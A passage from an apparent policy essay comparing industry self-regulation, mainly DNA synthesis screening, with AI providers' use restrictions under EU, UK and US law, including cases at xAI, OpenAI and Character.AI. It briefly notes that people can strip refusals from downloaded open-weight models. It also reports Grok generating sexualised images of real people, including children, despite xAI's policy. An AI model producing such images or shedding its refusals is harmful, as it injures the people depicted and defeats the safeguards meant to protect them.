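This gap hurts companies that screen. In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) say that they may struggle to match the prices of companies that don't, and may lose customers who want faster delivery and fewer questions. Several DNA companies told Hovde and colleagues that they didn't know how much screening was enough, or whether they were spending more on it than their competitors.

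Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 companies agreed to supply disguised DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the test misleading because its members had checked both the sequences and the customer, and the orders came from people connected with well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both sides may have a point, since the researchers were testing whether screening could spot a disguised sequence, while the IGSC was partly defending its judgement of the customer.

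### From guidance to a condition of funding

In October 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary screening guidance for companies that sell double-stranded DNA. Some companies complained that it was weaker than their existing practices. A 2015 report found that most companies followed the guidance. Since federal grants paid for much of the DNA sold in the United States, the report suggested bringing in the rest by requiring grant-funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened.

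The government took nearly a decade to adopt that idea. It expanded the guidance in 2023, and the 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening made screening a condition of federal research funding. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. The condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, and nine days later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

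The replacement was due that August but came 15 months late. Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who no longer knew which rules applied. The IGSC still had its protocol during this period, which shows one advantage of a code that doesn't depend on who is president.

The White House issued its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through screening that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test the suppliers by posing as an attacker. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for funding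 for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It may be hard to enforce, because NIST has a lot of work and no guaranteed funding for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who made this point but still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

The government used its purchasing power to make DNA suppliers screen their customers, while the Pentagon used its own to make AI companies drop their restrictions. In both cases a large buyer changed the terms far more quickly than competition for ordinary customers had.

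The new policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a company that sells only to them still has little reason to screen. Major American DNA companies have therefore supported laws that would cover the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for such laws (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). This costs the AI companies nothing and could help them, because an AI model's advice about a virus is less dangerous if nobody will sell the DNA.

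Bills in both chambers of Congress would require all nucleic acid suppliers to screen orders, but neither has passed. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that such rules can favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. Free screening software reduces that risk, but suppliers still have to pay experts to review flagged orders.

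The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. The European Commission, by contrast, proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

| | Position in late 2026 | Who must screen |
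|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued, full effect in October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers |
| European Union | Proposed law | Every company selling in the EU, if it passes |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Nobody |

### What the surviving codes have in common

All three industries feared that one company's failure would damage the rest. A nuclear accident turns the public against every reactor. The Chiasso affair hurt the reputation of all Swiss banks, and DNA companies worry that even a near miss would do the same to their industry. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that associations adopt them only in industries that the public and government distrust or think inherently unsafe. In other industries, an association that adopted a code would risk losing members for no obvious gain.

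The codes also had some form of inspection, and the government could step in if the codes failed. The nuclear and Swiss codes had penalties severe enough to matter to companies. The IGSC is the weakest on both inspection and penalties, and it also has the most obvious problem with companies staying outside.

A small membership seems to help but isn't essential. INPO has about 27 members and the IGSC started with five, while the Swiss CDB covers more than 200 banks. The CDB could work with so many members because nobody can run a bank in Switzerland without a licence, which gives the government control over any bank that might defect.

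Studying only the codes that lasted is a poor way to learn why they lasted, because codes that failed may have had the same features. The film Production Code had few members, a heavy fine and the threat of government censorship, and it still collapsed. Television stations needed government licences, but the Television Code still ended after an antitrust suit. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster had shamed the whole industry, but the programme didn't reduce pollution.

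Inspection and penalties therefore distinguish the successful codes from the failed ones somewhat better than shared fear does. But eight codes are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and a code can last without working, as the Swiss scandals show.

### When companies keep their promises

Statistical studies avoid part of this problem because they include companies that broke their promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) followed a sample of American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when sites that publicly committed to police themselves actually improved.

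Sites were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises something only to escape a penalty may stop trying once the threat has passed. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to keep their commitments, so self-regulation worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

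These sites already had to obey the Clean Air Act, so the study shows how promises work on top of a law but provides little evidence about promises made without one. INPO is a similar case, because the NRC has always overseen its members.

Penalties also affect who joins. Lenox and Nash's 2003 study compared four trade associations' programmes and found that heavier polluters were drawn to Responsible Care but not to the forestry industry's programme, which could expel members that didn't comply. A company that knows it could be publicly expelled has less reason to join just to improve its image.

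In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox used ten years of data on chemical companies and found evidence that companies may join a useful industry code to keep it alive, even when others take advantage of it. A large company gains the most from its industry's good name, and its departure might end the code, so it may stay when a small one would leave.

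### Whether AI providers meet these conditions

The table compares the three industries with AI providers on the five conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Swiss banks | DNA companies | AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes | No | Mostly | Few leading developers, many hosts |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Probably | Sometimes |
| Inspection | By other operators | By auditors | On joining, with government tests planned | Outside auditors promised at six companies |
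| A penalty that bites | Insurance and grades | Fines | Loss of federally funded customers from 2027 | None in common |
| Regulator in reserve | Can close a plant | Can withdraw a licence | Can restrict sales of some sequences | No general licensing in the US |

A code among the leading closed developers would have about as few members as the IGSC had at its founding. But the many inference hosts would probably stay outside it, and the share of the market outside the code matters as much in AI as in DNA synthesis.

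A failure at one AI provider is less certain to hurt the others. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, the public and legislators would probably blame the whole industry, but smaller scandals can help rivals. When OpenAI's Pentagon deal became unpopular, downloads of Claude rose. Scams and fake reviews also do their damage gradually and rarely lead back to one provider, so the industry may never get a shock like the one Three Mile Island gave nuclear utilities. Fear of a shared disaster may therefore support a code against weapons design better than one against covert surveillance.

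Inspecting a model provider could be easier than inspecting a nuclear plant. Anyone can open an account and send forbidden requests at very little cost, just as researchers sent disguised orders to 38 DNA companies. The tester would learn whether the model refused, but only an auditor inside the company could find out whether the provider was still watching for patterns of abuse across accounts. The outside auditors due under the White House accord may eventually check for this, although their remit is internal controls.

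Nuclear operators face an insurance penalty for leaving their common code, but no AI provider currently faces anything comparable. Government purchasing could create a financial penalty, as it will for DNA synthesis. An agency could refuse to buy from providers that don't monitor for certain kinds of misuse, so a host that wanted the contract would have to monitor for them. This wouldn't affect a host with only private customers.

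An industry code for AI is also harder to back with a regulator that could step in if the code failed, because no American agency licenses AI providers. Some legislatures have instead begun to ban particular uses.

The benchtop synthesiser is DNA screening's equivalent of an open-weight model. It makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so no outside supplier checks the order. Under the new American policy, machines sold to federally funded researchers must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University quoted by 王, worries about the many older machines already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it.

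The same approach would work less well for AI models. A synthesiser is a physical object that a manufacturer can lock and a government can trace. Anyone who downloads a model can copy it and remove its refusals.

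## AI use restrictions that law now imposes on every provider

A use restriction is easier to keep when the law imposes it on every provider. Customers who want the forbidden use then cannot lawfully buy it elsewhere, and rivals cannot lawfully undercut a careful provider by skipping the monitoring.

A provider can still save money by breaking the law, so the penalty has to exceed the savings. The European Union's AI Act sets fines for its banned practices at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The cap is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones. In the worked example, each customer pays $7, so 7% of turnover is 49 cents per customer, while ending monitoring saves $1. A small inference host could therefore profit from ending monitoring even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. Checking for just one banned practice should cost less than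 $1, so skipping only that check would save less. Regulators' power to take a product off the European market is probably a more serious threat to such a company than the fine.

### Article 5 and OpenAI's policy

Article 5 of the AI Act bans particular uses of AI. The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Four days earlier, OpenAI updated its policy "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog. OpenAI didn't name the AI Act, but its current policy has a counterpart to each of the eight bans. The table compares four of these pairs.

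| Practice | Article 5 | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Bans classifying people by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data |
| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Nearly the same |
| Predicting crime | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits | Nearly the same |
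| Live biometric identification in public | Banned for police, with exceptions such as terrorist threats | Banned for all customers |

Like Article 5 of the Act, Anthropic's policy bans using biometric data to work out someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality. Its ban on emotion recognition is broader than the Act's, which covers only workplaces and schools.

The law is the best explanation for this wording. Few customers wanted these uses, and a European customer couldn't lawfully get them from a rival. OpenAI also applies the bans to customers outside Europe, presumably because one standard contract is simpler than several. Copying a law into a contract is easy, so the matching wording doesn't show how carefully either company looks for violations.

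### xAI's image tools

Sexual content is a harder test because many people want it. In 2025 xAI added a "spicy" mode to its image and video generator, Grok Imagine. Late that year, users of the social network X began asking the Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

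xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so the failure was in enforcement. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

In January 2026 X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. X then said that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images of real people in places where the images were illegal.

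That last measure is good evidence that the law changed the company's behavior, because X applied the restriction only where a law required it. X had a competitive reason not to restrict Grok, since permissiveness was one of its selling points. Bad publicity probably also mattered.

The change didn't solve the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-generated images were still on the platform. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the court to make xAI build permanent safeguards. If she wins, liability could become a stronger constraint on AI companies in Britain.

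### OpenAI's plan for adult content

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. He presented the change as treating adults like adults. Competition may also have played a part, because xAI and several companion apps already offered sexual conversations.

OpenAI repeatedly postponed its adult content option, which still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI's usage policy doesn't ban erotica for adults, but ChatGPT still restricts it. xAI's product, by contrast, allowed more than its written policy did.

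No general American or EU law stops a chatbot from writing erotica for an adult, so statute doesn't directly explain OpenAI's delay in releasing an adult mode. Liability for harm to minors is a more likely reason. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and an adult mode is risky unless the company can reliably tell adults from children. OpenAI may also have had more profitable products to build.

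OpenAI has tightened its rules for teenagers. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users automatically. In October the non-profit Common Sense Media found that the promised guardrails weren't working properly, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. OpenAI's November policy also bans sexual or violent roleplay involving minors.

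### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. Other families also sued. In October 2025 the company announced that by 25 November it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, who it said were less than 10% of its users. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

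Liability seems to have influenced Character.AI more than statute did. California had passed a law on companion chatbots earlier that October, but it required reminders and safety procedures, not a ban on conversations with minors. The threat of a stricter law may also have contributed, because two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its ban.

The worked example shows why a company might accept this loss. Suppose it earns $6 per customer, checking ages costs $1 per customer, and excluding minors loses it 10% of its customers. Excluding them is more profitable if keeping them would add more than $1.60 per customer in expected legal costs.

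### Laws on intimate images and chatbots

Lawmakers have acted on both subjects since 2025. The table lists the main rules for companies.

| Law | What it requires | In force from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 | Civil fines |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms must act against illegal intimate images | March 2025 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
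| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| New York companion law | Disclosure and a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts | November 2025 | $15,000 a day |
| California companion law | Similar rules, with extra protection for minors | January 2026 | Private lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation |

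The American and British laws also punish individuals. Under the Take It Down Act, publishing an intimate image without consent can bring two years in prison, or three if it shows a minor. In February 2026, Britain made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent. Baker Donelson notes that Illinois bans AI therapy without a licensed professional's oversight, and that Nevada and Utah have similar rules.

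The EU's ban on intimate images is the closest of these laws to an acceptable use policy because it applies to the AI system itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5, and it took effect on 2 December. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such images. It also breaks the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes.

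The regulation suggests usage restrictions as a safeguard, along with refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. A written restriction alone would not be enough, because the safeguards must reliably prevent the images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the legal standard for every provider depends partly on what careful providers do. If the leading developers improve their filters, a provider that does nothing may fall below the standard. The standard could also stop rising if those developers cut their spending on safeguards.

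### What remains voluntary

The EU ban doesn't cover sexual images of people who have explicitly consented, or images that don't realistically depict an identifiable person. Anthropic's ban on all sexually explicit content goes far beyond it. OpenAI's bans on gambling and political campaigning also cover much that is lawful, as do the restrictions on weapons work that led to Anthropic losing its Pentagon contract. Companies can change these additional restrictions whenever they like.

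The law only partly covers human review of important decisions. European data protection law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan. OpenAI and Anthropic require customers everywhere to provide human review, including where no law does.

Safety conditions on releasing powerful models are also largely voluntary in the United States, and the White House accord has no legal force. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones, according to a comparison in the AI publication Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

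| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

These proposals would do more for safety conditions than for use restrictions. If every developer needed approval, a careful one would lose less by delaying a dangerous model, because its American rivals would face the same test. But a model that helps a customer write fraudulent emails is doing what the customer intended, so the SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions might not cover it. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

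### Downloaded models and sellers abroad

Regulators can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Under the EU regulation, the original developer may not be responsible if the model makes forbidden images only after someone modifies it significantly. The person who makes the images is still breaking the law, but regulators have to find that person before they can enforce it. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models more fully. They found that one in six women in the European Parliament was depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it online, and that most of the harm came from small sites, often based outside the EU.

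Early evidence on the new ban supports their concern. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest sites for making fake nude images were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the first day. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) put visits to the ten leading sites at over 38 million worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. The only site that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law, which put it within easy reach of EU regulators.

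One day is too short to judge a law, and an accessible site may be legal if its safeguards work. But outsiders couldn't verify those safeguards, and some regulators weren't ready. The Austrian Greens complained that Austria hadn't yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI Office, which oversees many large technology companies, was five months old.

App stores, search engines and payment companies may be easier for regulators to reach than the sites. The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. Those companies could enforce the restrictions as wholesalers enforced the Comics Code, except that a regulator can fine them for refusing.

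The law also does little for people outside the EU. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, criticises the AI Act for still allowing companies to export systems they can't sell in Europe.

### Slow enforcement against large companies

Large companies within regulators' reach can also avoid penalties for a long time. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the European Commission, Ofcom, and the British and Irish data protection authorities all opened formal investigations connected with sexualised AI images. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, almost a year after the scandal.

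The EU's Digital Services Act should already have helped, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new bans as much as it needs to enforce existing rules, which is a fair question while this case remains undecided. There is still reason to do both, since the new ban applies to small providers that the Digital Services Act's strictest duties don't cover.

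Gaps in a law's coverage can also slow regulators. Ofcom explained in February 2026 that it could investigate X but not the creation of images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act didn't cover every kind of chatbot.

### When a law becomes a ceiling

A statute sets minimum restrictions, but companies and their customers can treat them as the most anyone may ask for. X blocked some images only where they were illegal. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" did the same on a larger scale by leaving Anthropic no room for restrictions stricter than the law.

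The AI Act generally prevents EU member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, except where the Act allows it. A country that wanted to ban emotion recognition in shops, for example, might need the EU to change the Act. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

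Providers that copy a statute's wording can also copy its loopholes. Article 5 and OpenAI's policy both ban predicting crime "solely" from a person's traits or profile. A police contractor could add a person's arrest record to the calculation and argue that neither ban applies, although police use of OpenAI's models would still need OpenAI's approval.
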